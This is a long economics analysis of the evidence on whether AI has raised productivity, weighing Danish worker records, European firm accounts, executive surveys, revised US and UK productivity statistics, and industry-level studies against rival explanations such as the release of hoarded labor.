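Public records can show whether firms that use AI have changed, without relying on anyone's impression. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to monthly official records of pay, hours and occupation. They chose 11 occupations where chatbots should have an early effect, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers.

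Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar colleagues who did not, by about 9 percent where the employer encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent elsewhere. The records show that these workers already earned more before ChatGPT appeared, so the difference does not by itself show that AI raised their pay.

To deal with such differences, Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences. They calculated how much chatbot users' pay changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and subtracted the change for comparable non-users. This removes any constant pay advantage that users had. The estimate is correct if the two groups' pay would have changed equally without chatbots. To check this, the researchers compared pay trends before the release. Users' pay had already been growing slightly faster, so they also adjusted for that trend.

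They found no effect on average pay or hours and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after the release. The same held for total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Even workers who said they saved more than an hour a day had no detectable gain in pay.

These findings rule out large cuts in hours at the firms that embraced chatbots, which is one way AI could have raised productivity. They do not rule out higher output, because an employer can sell more without paying its staff more. The company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022, so the two could not test for effects on sales per employee. A method that can only rule out effects above 2 percent would also probably miss the gains of a few tenths of a percent that executives report.

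In the Danish survey, where respondents could give more than one answer, about 85 percent of chatbot users said they moved saved time to other tasks, about 30 percent spent more of it on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks or more leisure. So people mostly keep working, but not necessarily on anything their employer can sell. Of the new tasks that workers attributed to AI, 35 percent involved checking its output or making sure its use complied with rules, and another 26 percent involved fitting it into existing work. Some teachers now spend time detecting homework that students wrote with chatbots.

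### European company accounts

A study of company accounts found a much larger effect. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses survey answers and accounts from more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. It finds that adopting AI raises a European firm's labor productivity by 4 percent in the short run, with no change in employment. Medium-sized and large firms gain most.

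Well-run firms tend to be both more productive and quicker to adopt AI, so the researchers used predicted adoption in place of each European firm's own decision. They matched the firm with US firms similar in sector, size, investment and other respects, and based the prediction on the share of those US firms that had adopted AI. Managers of a European firm don't influence adoption at the US firms, so differences in predicted adoption should not reflect differences in management between otherwise similar European firms.

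This method, called an instrumental variable, relies on the strong assumption that US adoption is related to European productivity only through AI. If large firms that invest heavily in software were adopting AI but also becoming more productive for other reasons in both the US and Europe, the estimated effect of AI would include those other gains.

Another reason to doubt that AI alone produced the 4 percent gain is the amount of investment it would have required. The paper attributes the gain to capital deepening, partly because employment did not fall. In standard growth accounting, if capital earns a third of income, capital per worker would have to rise by 12 percent to raise output per worker by 4 percent. Few firms spend that much on AI, and in the CFO Survey capital deepening explained only about 15 percent of the implied gain. Firms that adopted AI may have been investing heavily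 in other things at the same time.

Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* gives adoption rates of 45 percent among large firms and 24 percent among small ones. At those rates, a 4 percent gain for adopters would mean an average gain of roughly 1 to 1.8 percent across all firms, several times the 0.29 percent that executives reported in the four-country survey. Different periods may explain part of the gap. The European data cover 2019 to 2024, according to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), so they begin well before ChatGPT. Firms that used AI in 2019 were probably using systems built for a particular purpose, such as forecasting demand, rather than giving their staff a chatbot.

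Other company records do not show a clear gain. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, from 2016 to 2025, the largest US listed companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee than the others. The comparison does not correct for which firms adopt AI, and struggling companies may turn to it because their productivity is low. *From the firm- to the application-level* summarises a study of US establishments in 2017 and 2021, which found losses at older establishments soon after they adopted AI, followed by gains. Averages over firms at different stages of adoption could therefore hide both the early losses and the later gains.

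These studies also do not show how much of an adopting firm's gain comes from customers taken from rivals. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes to test this with Canadian company records.

### How far off executives' answers may be

Executives probably overstate the gain to the firm when they report on output per worker or staff efficiency. They rely partly on what employees tell them, and METR's first trial showed that people can believe they are faster when they are slower. Even when employees judge their speed correctly, much of the saved time goes into work that brings in no revenue. If the CFO Survey's implied gain is roughly right, its respondents overstated the gain in revenue per worker by about 1.2 percentage points in 2025.

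Answers about sales per employee are more likely to be too low, because gains too small to notice count as zero. The most plausible range for the true gain in the United States is the middle of the table above, from 0.3 to 1.1 percent. Danish workers seldom take saved time as leisure, so more than a tiny share of it probably becomes output, but they spend so much of it on checking and reorganising that it can hardly all become output. If the true US gain is in this range, the US executives' average of 0.24 percent was too low, but by less than 1 percentage point. With the European estimate, the error could be larger. The true gain could also be close to zero if most workers misjudge their time savings as badly as METR's programmers did in early 2025.

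Some survey answers that look wrong are accurate. In METR's second trial, some programmers said AI had changed the quality of their work, for example by letting them write more tests and documentation. A company benefits from this work, but if it charges the same price and sells the same number of licences, its finance chief is right to report no change in sales per employee. That answer is wrong only if it is taken as a measure of what AI has done for the programmers or their customers.

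Humlum and Vestergaard already know which Danish workplaces encouraged chatbots and which did not. With company accounts for the years after 2022, they could test directly whether sales per employee changed differently in the two groups.

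## National productivity statistics since 2021, compared with the survey answers

If AI has raised output per hour at US firms by 0.3 to 1.1 percent so far, the gain is small compared with changes in the national figure, which fell by 1.5 percent in 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour was about 16 percent higher than at the end of 2019, and nearly 5 percent higher than it would have been at the growth rate of the previous business cycle.

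### The US record since 2019

The table covers nonfarm business, which produces about 76 percent of US GDP. The growth rates for 2021 to 2023 come from the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and those for 2024 and 2025 from the August edition. The latest rate is the headline figure in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The last two columns are approximations based on the Bureau's index levels and growth rates.

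| Period | Growth of output per hour | Growth of output | Growth of hours | Output per hour relative to end of 2019 | The same at 1.5% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | | | +4% | +1% |
| 2021 | +2.1% | +7.6% | +5.4% | +6% | +2% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | +2.5% | +4.0% | +5% | +4% |
| 2023 | +2.0% | +3.1% | +1.1% | +7% | +6% |
| 2024 | +3.0% | +2.9% | −0.1% | +10% | +7% |
| 2025 | +2.1% | +2.5% | +0.4% | +12% | +9% |
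| Year to Q3 2026 | +2.1% | | | +16% | +11% |

Output per hour jumped in 2020 largely because restaurants, hotels and shops closed. They produce less per hour than most businesses, so closing them raised the average. When they reopened, hours grew faster than output, and the gain disappeared. The fall was steepest in the first half of 2022. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Revised Slightly Higher in Q3* (2022) gives declines at annual rates of 5.9 percent in the first quarter and 4.1 percent in the second. By the third quarter, output per hour had been lower than a year earlier for three quarters in a row, which had not happened since 1982.

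Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, firms' output rose by 6.0 percent, while their hours of work rose by only 0.7 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours at 0.1 percent, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the economist Philip Luck at CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts output growth at about 5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3 percent. By contrast, output growth has recently stayed near its earlier pace while hours growth has slowed. Luck compares this with the recovery after 2009, when firms raised output per hour mainly by employing fewer people. He writes that hours are now falling, but in the Bureau's figures they have been roughly flat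 since 2024. The years after 2009 are also an imperfect precedent for 2024 and 2025 because the economy was then recovering from a deep recession.

### How the start date changes the growth rate

Economists can get very different growth rates from the same data because output per hour rose so much in 2020 and then fell in 2022.

| Measured from | To | Growth a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | Q3 2026 | 2.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
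| Average of 2020 | Q3 2026 | about 1.7% | calculation from the Bureau's data |
| First quarter of 2021 | Q3 2025 | 1.3% | The Productivity Institute |
| Average of 2022 | Q3 2026 | about 2.4% | calculation from the Bureau's data |
| Start of 2023 | Q3 2025 | 2.7% | Batten |

The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, gives the lowest figure, measured from near the pandemic peak. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* gives the highest, measured from soon after the 2022 decline. Measured from early 2021, output per hour grew no faster than in the previous business cycle, when it grew by 1.5 percent a year.

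In 2022, output per hour was still about 1 percent above where growth of 1.5 percent a year since 2019 would have put it, so the fast growth since 2022 is not just a recovery from an unusually low level. Measuring growth from 2021 is more misleading than measuring it from 2022, because output per hour in 2021 was about 4 percent above that path.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. The Bureau's 1.5 percent covers 2007 to 2019, which includes the financial crisis. CSIS uses 2013 to 2019, when growth was about 1.3 percent a year, and finds an acceleration of 1.1 points to 2.4 percent since 2022. Comparing 2.2 percent since 2019 with the Bureau's 1.5 percent gives an acceleration of 0.7 points. Neither recent rate is high by historical standards, since US output per hour has grown by about 2.1 percent a year since 1947. The acceleration may therefore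 reflect the end of a slow period as much as the start of a fast one.

### Revisions to output and hours

In January 2026, the Bureau reported that output per hour had risen at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that the economy was surprisingly efficient and that analysts were struggling to explain why. The forecasting firm Capital Economics took the surge as a sign that the AI boom was bringing lasting benefits beyond data-center investment. In the same release, growth over the whole year was lower, at 1.9 percent, because output per hour had fallen in the first quarter.

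Both numbers have since changed, as have most of those that followed.

| Growth of output per hour | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, annual average | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Q3 2025, annual rate | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q3 2025, compared with a year earlier | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Q4 2025, annual rate | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Q1 2026, annual rate | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Q2 2026, annual rate | 1.4% | 2.1% |

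The upward revisions for 2024 and most of 2025 came from lower estimates of hours. The Bureau estimates payroll hours from a monthly survey of employers, and once a year it corrects the employment figures with much fuller records. In March 2026 this correction lowered hours for six quarters in a row, starting in spring 2024, and left output unchanged, so estimated productivity rose. The later estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 fell because the Bureau revised output growth down from 2.6 to 1.3 percent.

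The March correction raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. That 0.2-point change is twice the annual gain from AI that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues. Even if the executives are right, nobody could detect the gain by comparing successive releases of the national figure.

Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the past year, which is also near the bottom of the range for annual growth since late 2024. Growth in the year to the first quarter of 2026 was 2.9 percent, mostly because it was measured from a weak first quarter of 2025. The slowdown from 2.9 to 2.1 percent is therefore no stronger evidence against AI raising productivity than the jump to 4.9 percent was for it.

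### What remains after capital and utilization

Output per hour can rise because firms add equipment or because staff work harder. Utilization-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to exclude both effects. According to CSIS, the San Francisco Fed's measure of it grew by 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent. Luck writes that almost no growth remains after removing the effect of working people and equipment harder.

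The difference of about 2.4 points between the two numbers includes capital deepening and changes in the quality of the workforce, as well as utilization. If capital per hour grew by 3 percent and capital earns a third of income, capital deepening would account for 1 point, leaving 1.4 points for utilization and labor quality together. That 1 point would not be a temporary gain, because the equipment firms have bought stays in place when the business cycle turns.

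Fernald's method estimates utilization from changes in hours per worker. Suppose a 1 percent rise in hours per worker in one industry has usually come with a 1.5 percent rise in utilization. If the industry's staff go from 40 hours a week to 40.4, the method subtracts 1.5 points from its TFP growth. If the true relationship has weakened since the pandemic and utilization rose by only 0.5 percent, the method subtracts 1 point too much. It can also subtract too little, for example when a firm keeps surplus staff on full hours in a slack year and later finds enough work for them. The firm then becomes more productive without any change in hours per worker.

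Errors in the underlying data add to the uncertainty. The Bureau's August tables show business-sector output per hour growing 3.0 percent over the same four quarters, half a point more than CSIS reports. If output grew half a point more and everything else stayed the same, utilization-adjusted TFP would have grown almost 0.6 percent, not 0.07 percent. Four quarters is also a short period for this purpose, and growth in output per hour has since recovered from an annual rate of 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 3.6 percent in the third. The near-zero result is a reason to doubt that technology drove most of the growth over the four quarters CSIS studied, but it does not rule out a contribution of a few tenths of a point.

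Growth in utilization-adjusted TFP is hard to reconcile with the CFO Survey. Finance chiefs' answers implied a gain from AI of 0.6 percent in 2025, of which about 85 percent, or 0.5 points, was revenue-based TFP. If the whole economy had gained that much, other factors would have had to lower utilization-adjusted TFP by about 0.4 points over almost the same period, whereas a gain of 0.1 points a year would require no such offset. An offset of 0.4 points is possible, given the errors just described and the role of prices in revenue-based TFP.

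CSIS also compares longer periods and finds that labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. If capital earns a third of income, this slowdown adds roughly 0.4 points to capital deepening, because the same capital is spread over fewer hours, and 0.9 points to measured TFP. The Bureau puts labor's share of output at 53 percent, the lowest since 1947, and at that share the effect on TFP would be about 0.7 points. Growth in capital also slowed, which reduces capital deepening and raises the share of the productivity gain attributed to TFP.

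Luck attributes the slower growth in labor to firms that kept too many workers during the pandemic and later let the surplus shrink. After he subtracts this effect, technology's contribution is slightly negative. But the subtraction assumes that surplus labor caused the whole slowdown. If hours grew more slowly because more people retired or fewer immigrants arrived, firms lost workers they needed, and keeping output growing at the old rate required a real improvement. National totals cannot show which happened.

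### The United Kingdom and the euro area

Executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany reported almost the same gain from AI, between 0.24 and 0.29 percent over three years, and most of their firms use AI. If AI were the main reason for the US acceleration, the other two countries should show a similar acceleration, unless American firms use AI much more intensively.

McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8 percent above its 2019 average. That is about 1.2 percent a year, roughly half the American rate since the end of 2019. The British figure covers the whole economy, including government, while the American one covers only nonfarm business.

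The estimate of even this modest growth is recent, because the Office for National Statistics adopted a new way of estimating hours in November 2026. Under the previous method, based on a household survey, output per hour was only 3.4 percent above 2019, a rise of 0.5 percent a year. Both methods use the same output, which grew by 7.9 percent, but the old one implies that hours rose by about 4 percent, while the new one shows a fall of 0.9 percent. The choice of method therefore changes estimated British productivity by more than 5 percent, ten times the half a percent that executives in the Bank of England's panel now attribute to AI.

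Over the latest year, output per hour rose by 2.5 percent in Britain and 2.1 percent in American nonfarm business. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles cite a Financial Times suggestion that AI adoption may have contributed to the British economy's strong performance, along with firms' resilience to uncertainty about the conflict in Iran. British executives report the largest gains from AI in professional services and in information and communications, which were among the strongest contributors to GDP growth in the third quarter. But the executives' figure of half a percent over three years is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, a small part of the 2.5 percent rise.

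Recent GDP growth has been weaker in the euro area than in the United States and Britain. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP shrank in France and did not grow in Italy, while it rose by 0.8 percent in the United States and 0.7 percent in Britain. Quarterly GDP growth is only loosely related to productivity, since hours worked may also have changed. Capital Economics judged in early 2026 that productivity growth was significantly stronger in the United States than in other developed economies.

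These contrasts suggest that wide use of AI is not enough to produce fast national productivity growth. If executives are right that the gains have been about equal across countries, AI probably does not explain the difference in productivity growth between them either. However, the contrasts do not show how much AI has added in any one country. Suppose AI had raised output per hour by half a percent in both the United States and Germany, while high energy prices had lowered it by 1 percent in Germany alone. German productivity would have fallen even though German firms gained just as much from AI as American firms.

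American firms may also use AI more heavily than the adoption rates suggest, and the United States has most of the leading AI companies. A fairer test would compare each country's productivity acceleration with how heavily its firms use AI. Even that would be weak evidence, because there are few countries to compare and there have been many other shocks since 2020.

### The surveys on a national scale

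The table converts the survey answers into percentage points a year to make them comparable with national productivity growth. It compares the results with two estimates of how much that growth has accelerated, 1.1 points by CSIS's measure and 0.7 points from the Bureau's comparison of business cycles.

| Estimate of AI's effect | As reported | Points a year | Share of 1.1 points | Share of 0.7 points |
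|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, US executives | 0.24% over three years | 0.08 | 7% | 11% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | 0.29% over three years | 0.10 | 9% | 14% |
| The same survey, later revision | 0.2 points a year | 0.20 | 18% | 29% |
| Range suggested by US workers' time savings | 0.3 to 1.1% since late 2022 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 8 to 29% | 12 to 45% |
| CFO Survey, implied gain | 0.6% in 2025 | 0.60 | 55% | 86% |
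| CFO Survey, perceived gain | 1.8% in 2025 | 1.80 | more than all | more than all |

The CFO Survey's implied gain seems to account for about half of the acceleration or more. The other way to read the survey's question is that 0.6 percent is AI's total effect so far. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was almost 5 percent higher than it would have been if it had grown by 1.3 percent a year since 2022, and a total effect of 0.6 percent would account for only about an eighth of that difference.

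The perceived gain is implausible for the whole economy. Output per hour grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, so if AI had added 1.8 points, all other sources together would have added only 0.3 points. Their contribution would have had to fall sharply just as businesses began using AI. This supports the view that many finance chiefs were thinking of faster work rather than output in the national accounts.

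Spreading a three-year gain evenly probably understates its current pace. British executives raised their estimate from 0.29 to about 0.5 percent within a year, so more of the gain seems to be recent. For the same reason, AI can explain less of the growth in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026. But output per hour grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, which would be unexpected if AI were the main cause.

### Where the comparison breaks down

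The surveys measure sales or revenue, while national output is measured as value added. A firm with sales of $400,000 per employee that gains 0.24 percent from AI sells about $960 more per employee. If it pays $1,000 per employee for AI, its value added does not rise. The payment is still part of the AI supplier's output, so the economy as a whole has gained something. Savings on outside services, like the wholesaler's on translation, raise value added but not sales. The CFO Survey's revenue figures also include price increases.

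Executives in both surveys also reported productivity per employee, while the national figures are per hour. In Britain, output per hour is 8.8 percent above its 2019 level, but output per worker is only 5.6 percent higher, because the average employee works fewer hours. If AI let staff finish the same work in a shorter week, national output per hour would rise but sales per employee would not. In the United States, such a reduction in hours would also make the utilization adjustment inaccurate, because the adjustment counts shorter hours as a sign that firms are less busy.

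The surveys weight firms equally or by number of employees when averaging their answers, but a firm's share of output matters more for national productivity. Suppose a group of firms with 10 percent of employees produces 30 percent of output, and AI raises its productivity by 5 percent while other firms gain nothing. The average gain weighted by employees is 0.5 percent, but national output per hour rises by 1.5 percent. In Britain, firms with higher output per worker are more likely to use AI, so the surveys may understate the national gain.

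The surveys also miss companies that did not exist when researchers recruited the panels, and they may miss the makers of AI. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. In the late 1990s, rising efficiency among makers of computers and chips was an important part of the acceleration in national productivity. An insurance executive estimating AI's effect on her own company's sales cannot include gains at the companies that make AI. She may, however, count customers won from a rival, which adds nothing to national output.

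Several of these problems suggest that the survey figures are too low. Correcting for them could plausibly double or triple the gain of 0.1 points a year that Yotzov and colleagues found. To explain the whole acceleration, the gain would have to be about ten times what they found, and most of the errors would have to be underestimates.

### Economists' estimates of AI's contribution

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they consider large and lasting effects likely in the future. They do not estimate how much AI has contributed to date.

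*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve analysis, describes an economy still building up AI capacity. It finds that AI-related investment added meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, although imports of computers and parts offset much of it in some quarters. Building a data center adds to demand and employment, which can raise GDP without making anyone more productive. Total AI investment is therefore a different measure from executives' reports of what AI did for their sales.

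Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, makes the same distinction. He describes AI as mainly a source of demand whose effect on supply may be growing, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He estimates that AI has added perhaps 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019, or about 0.14 points a year if most of that came after the release of ChatGPT. On Furman's figures, output per hour has grown by 2.1 percent a year since 2019, leaving it about 4 points higher than if it had grown by 1.5 percent a year. AI's estimated contribution is roughly an eighth of that difference.

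Furman thinks perhaps 10 percent of firms have learned to use AI well and become much more productive, most have yet to use it on a large scale, and others have temporarily lost productivity because they are paying people to work out how to use it. His 10 percent is close to the 11 percent of firms in the four-country survey that reported any effect. If such a group produces 10 percent of output, its members would need an average gain of about 5 percent to raise national productivity by half a percent on their own, and more if other firms are losing productivity. The most common answer among surveyed executives who reported a gain was lower, at less than 5 percent.

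Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP growth had turned negative in 2026. He saw no AI miracle that could justify lower interest rates. He spoke in July, before the Bureau raised its estimates for the first two quarters and reported a strong third, so his judgment about 2026 now looks too pessimistic. Even if he is right about 2024 and 2025, AI could still have contributed to growth in those years, because the computers and software that firms buy for AI count as capital, and some of the gain could appear as capital deepening.

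Capital Economics is the most optimistic about what AI has already done, but it relied on two strong quarters and a comparison with the decade before the pandemic. It puts growth in that decade at around 1 percent a year. The faster growth began before generative AI was in wide use, so the comparison cannot show that AI caused the difference. Furman's estimate and the later answers to the survey by Yotzov and colleagues agree more closely, at between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year. They are not entirely independent, because economists who follow the subject know the surveys.

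A contribution of that size matters to public finances if it lasts. Luck reports that in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the official US budget forecasts, adjusted for AI's effect on productivity for the first time. The Office calculates that raising productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year reduces federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years.

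## Industry data: AI use, released surplus labor and shrinking sectors

National totals cannot show whether US firms now need fewer hours of work because their methods have improved or because they previously had too many workers. Economists have therefore compared industries, which differ in how much they use AI and in how many surplus workers they kept during the pandemic. Productivity grows faster in industries that use AI heavily, but it did before the pandemic too, and AI use explains very little about which industries contributed most to the recent pickup in productivity growth.

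### What a comparison of industries can show

If AI caused the pickup in productivity growth, growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Suppose output per hour in insurance, where many firms use AI, grew by 1 percent a year before 2022 and by 3 percent a year afterwards, while in construction, where few do, it grew by 1 percent a year throughout. The 2-point rise in insurance would be evidence that AI contributed, because a general rise in demand should have raised growth in both industries. But if output per hour in insurance had grown by 3 percent a year all along, its lead over construction would not be evidence that AI contributed to the pickup.

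Even an acceleration can have other causes. Productivity growth may lead to AI use instead of the other way round, because companies that are becoming more productive can afford to experiment. Industries with many AI users also tend to have an educated workforce. In *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery*, Bass and Leukhina (2025) found that productivity tended to grow faster in industries with more AI use and in those with more college graduates. With so few industries to compare, it is hard to tell which mattered.

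The data are also limited. Researchers have consistent figures on AI use for only about 19 sectors, so one unusual sector can change the result, and the detailed productivity accounts appear long after the year they describe. Comparing industries cannot detect small gains. US executives' answers to the four-country survey imply a gain of about 0.1 percentage points a year, while growth rates differ between industries by several points for many other reasons. The comparison would also show no effect if AI had helped every industry equally.

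### AI use and the national pickup

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, combines Chicago Fed data on quarterly output per hour by industry with Census Bureau survey data on the share of firms using AI (the Business Trends and Outlook Survey). It compares the period from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025 with 2010–2019.

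To find out where the national pickup came from, they calculated each industry's contribution by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of value added. An industry with 2 percent of value added and 10 percent productivity growth contributes 0.2 percentage points to national productivity growth, the same as an industry with 20 percent of value added and 1 percent growth.

The combined contributions rose from 1.2 points a year before the pandemic to about 2.5 points. Retail trade, information, real estate, and professional, scientific and technical services contributed most in both periods, and their contributions nearly doubled on average. Within information, the gains moved from broadcasting and telecommunications to publishing and data processing. In professional services, the gains were concentrated in computer systems design and a mixed group of smaller professions. Mining and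 nondurable goods manufacturing, which includes food and chemicals, also went from small or negative contributions to substantial positive ones, so the gains were not limited to industries that look like AI users.

Çakır Melek and Miller tested the link with AI in two ways.

| What they compared with AI use | Difference for an industry where 10 points more firms use AI | Variation explained (R²) |
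|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, late 2023 to mid-2025 | +2.0 points a year | 0.19 |
| Change in contribution to national growth since 2010–2019 | +0.04 points a year | 0.03 |

R² is the share of the differences between industries that the fitted line accounts for. AI use accounts for about a fifth of the differences in growth, a moderate link, but only 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry added to the pickup. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers report using AI.

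Industry size explains part of the contrast, since a small industry can grow fast without adding much to the national figure. Because the comparison with growth rates leaves out the years before 2020, it cannot distinguish industries that sped up from those that have always grown fast, like the hypothetical insurers with 3 percent growth throughout.

Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, looked at those earlier years in a July 2026 analysis. Axios' *Productivity is booming* reports that he found higher productivity growth in sectors with high AI adoption, but that their lead dates from before the pandemic. This makes the Kansas City study's R² of 0.19 much weaker evidence that AI raises productivity than it first appears. Software companies and consultancies may simply tend to become more productive quickly and also to try new software early.

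Tedeschi attributes the recent gains to heavier use of existing capital, such as longer production runs in factories and fuller hotels. A hotel can rent out more rooms with the same reception staff, which raises output per hour while the rooms stay full. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* gives some support to this view. New manufacturing capacity is almost entirely in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which make up about 3 percent of manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is below its pre-pandemic level, so any extra output there has to come from existing plants. However, Tedeschi also lists server racks and clusters of AI chips among the capital now in heavier use. Demand for those presumably comes largely from AI, so his explanation does not rule out a role for AI, and he told Axios that it probably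 has one.

### How concentrated the gains are

Çakır Melek and Miller say the productivity pickup is not yet broad-based. They added up industries' contributions from lowest to highest. The running total is negative at first because output per hour fell in some industries, and it becomes positive only after the count has covered about 64 percent of value added, so the remaining 36 percent accounts for the entire net gain. They note that new technologies often raise productivity in a few industries first, so a concentrated pickup could be an early stage of a broad one.

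But concentration on this scale is not new. *Quarterly Industry-Level Labor Productivity Data for the U.S.* (Hobijn, Mestieri and colleagues, 2025), by the economists who built the Chicago Fed's dataset, makes the same calculation for 2008 to 2019, when productivity grew slowly. The running total also became positive at around 64 percent. The more important change is in the share of value added produced by industries with falling output per hour, which rose from 25 percent before the pandemic to 31 percent between the end of 2019 and mid-2024. Wholesale trade, insurance and transportation were prominent among these industries. The fall in insurance productivity fits poorly with the expectation that AI will raise productivity first in office work.

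The pickup looks more general in broader categories. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* finds similar pickups in manufacturing and among nonfinancial corporations, which together cover much of the economy. This is compatible with the Kansas City result, because a few strong industries can raise the average for such large groups.

The evidence from TFP by industry is also mixed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026), TFP grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 in the management of companies, at 3.0 percent a year. This was followed by mining and by professional and technical services, at 2.5 percent each, even though professional firms are among the heaviest users of AI and mining companies among the lightest.

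### The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimate

The most favorable industry evidence for AI comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) ranked 19 sectors by the share of firms using AI in Census surveys and called the top quarter AI-intensive. In 2022 these were information, real estate and leasing, professional services, the management of companies, and education. Highfill and Samuels then used difference-in-differences, as Humlum and Vestergaard did for Danish workers. They tested whether the gap in growth between the 11 industries in these sectors and 50 others changed in 2022 and 2023, compared with the gap since 1998.

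In the main model, TFP in AI-intensive industries grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster than the earlier pattern would predict, and labor productivity grew 1.3 points faster.

| Average growth a year | Through 2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, AI-intensive industries | 2.91% | 2.99% | +0.08 points |
| Output per hour, other industries | 1.24% | 0.02% | −1.22 points |
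| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 points |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 points |

Growth in output per hour hardly changed in the AI-intensive industries. Almost all of the 1.3-point effect arises because that growth stopped in the other industries. The finding that AI saves labor also comes almost entirely from changes in the other industries, where labor's contribution to output growth rose from 0.07 to 0.94 points. In the AI-intensive industries it rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.86 points.

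Highfill and Samuels assume that the business cycle affects AI-intensive industries and the comparison group equally. This assumption is hard to accept for 2022 and 2023, when hotels, restaurants and airlines were hiring again after the pandemic while software companies had never closed. The hiring alone would lower productivity growth in the comparison group and make AI-intensive industries look better. The TFP result is somewhat more convincing, since about three-fifths of it reflects an improvement in the AI-intensive industries themselves.

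That improvement is still too large for AI to explain on its own. Across all industries, only 5.2 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they had used or tested AI in 2020–2022, and a quarter did not know whether they had. The threshold for counting an industry as AI-intensive was little more than 7 percent of firms. If AI users produced 10 percent of such an industry's output, their annual TFP growth would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points to raise the industry's by 2.1 points. Heavy users are often large companies with a bigger share of output, but no company survey or experiment suggests firm-wide gains of that size in 2022.

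When Highfill and Samuels sorted the industries by their AI use in 2018 instead, the estimated effects fell to 0.9 points for TFP and 0.6 for labor productivity, and neither was statistically significant. The only change in the top group was that finance and insurance replaced education. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary. They did not separate companies that make AI from those that use it, so a software company's success in selling AI may count as a gain from using it.

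### Surplus workers kept through the pandemic

In the CSIS study, Luck tested AI against a rival explanation, the release of hoarded labor. If firms kept more workers than they needed through the pandemic and later let the surplus shrink, hours should have grown most slowly after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. Luck estimated how much surplus labor each industry had kept through 2021 and compared it with the later slowdown in the industry's hours growth, which he calls labor compression. The relationship was clear and statistically significant.

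He ran the same test on six measures of AI exposure, including one based on what people ask AI to do in about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. None of the six predicted which industries slowed their hours growth or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. When he entered over-retention and an AI measure in the same regression, over-retention still predicted the slowdown in hours, but AI exposure did not.

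Luck also considers whether firms had fired people in 2020 and then hired them back. If they had, the industries with the deepest cuts would have shown a rebound in hours. Instead, the industries that had held on to their workers later showed the largest slowdown.

It is somewhat unclear what over-retention measures, because Luck does not give the formula in the article, though he offers the details and code on request. The formula matters because any measure based on hours in 2021 can produce part of the result mechanically. If hours in an industry were unusually high that year, or if statisticians had overestimated them, the industry would appear to have surplus workers in 2021 and slow hours growth afterwards, even if no firm had kept more workers than it needed.

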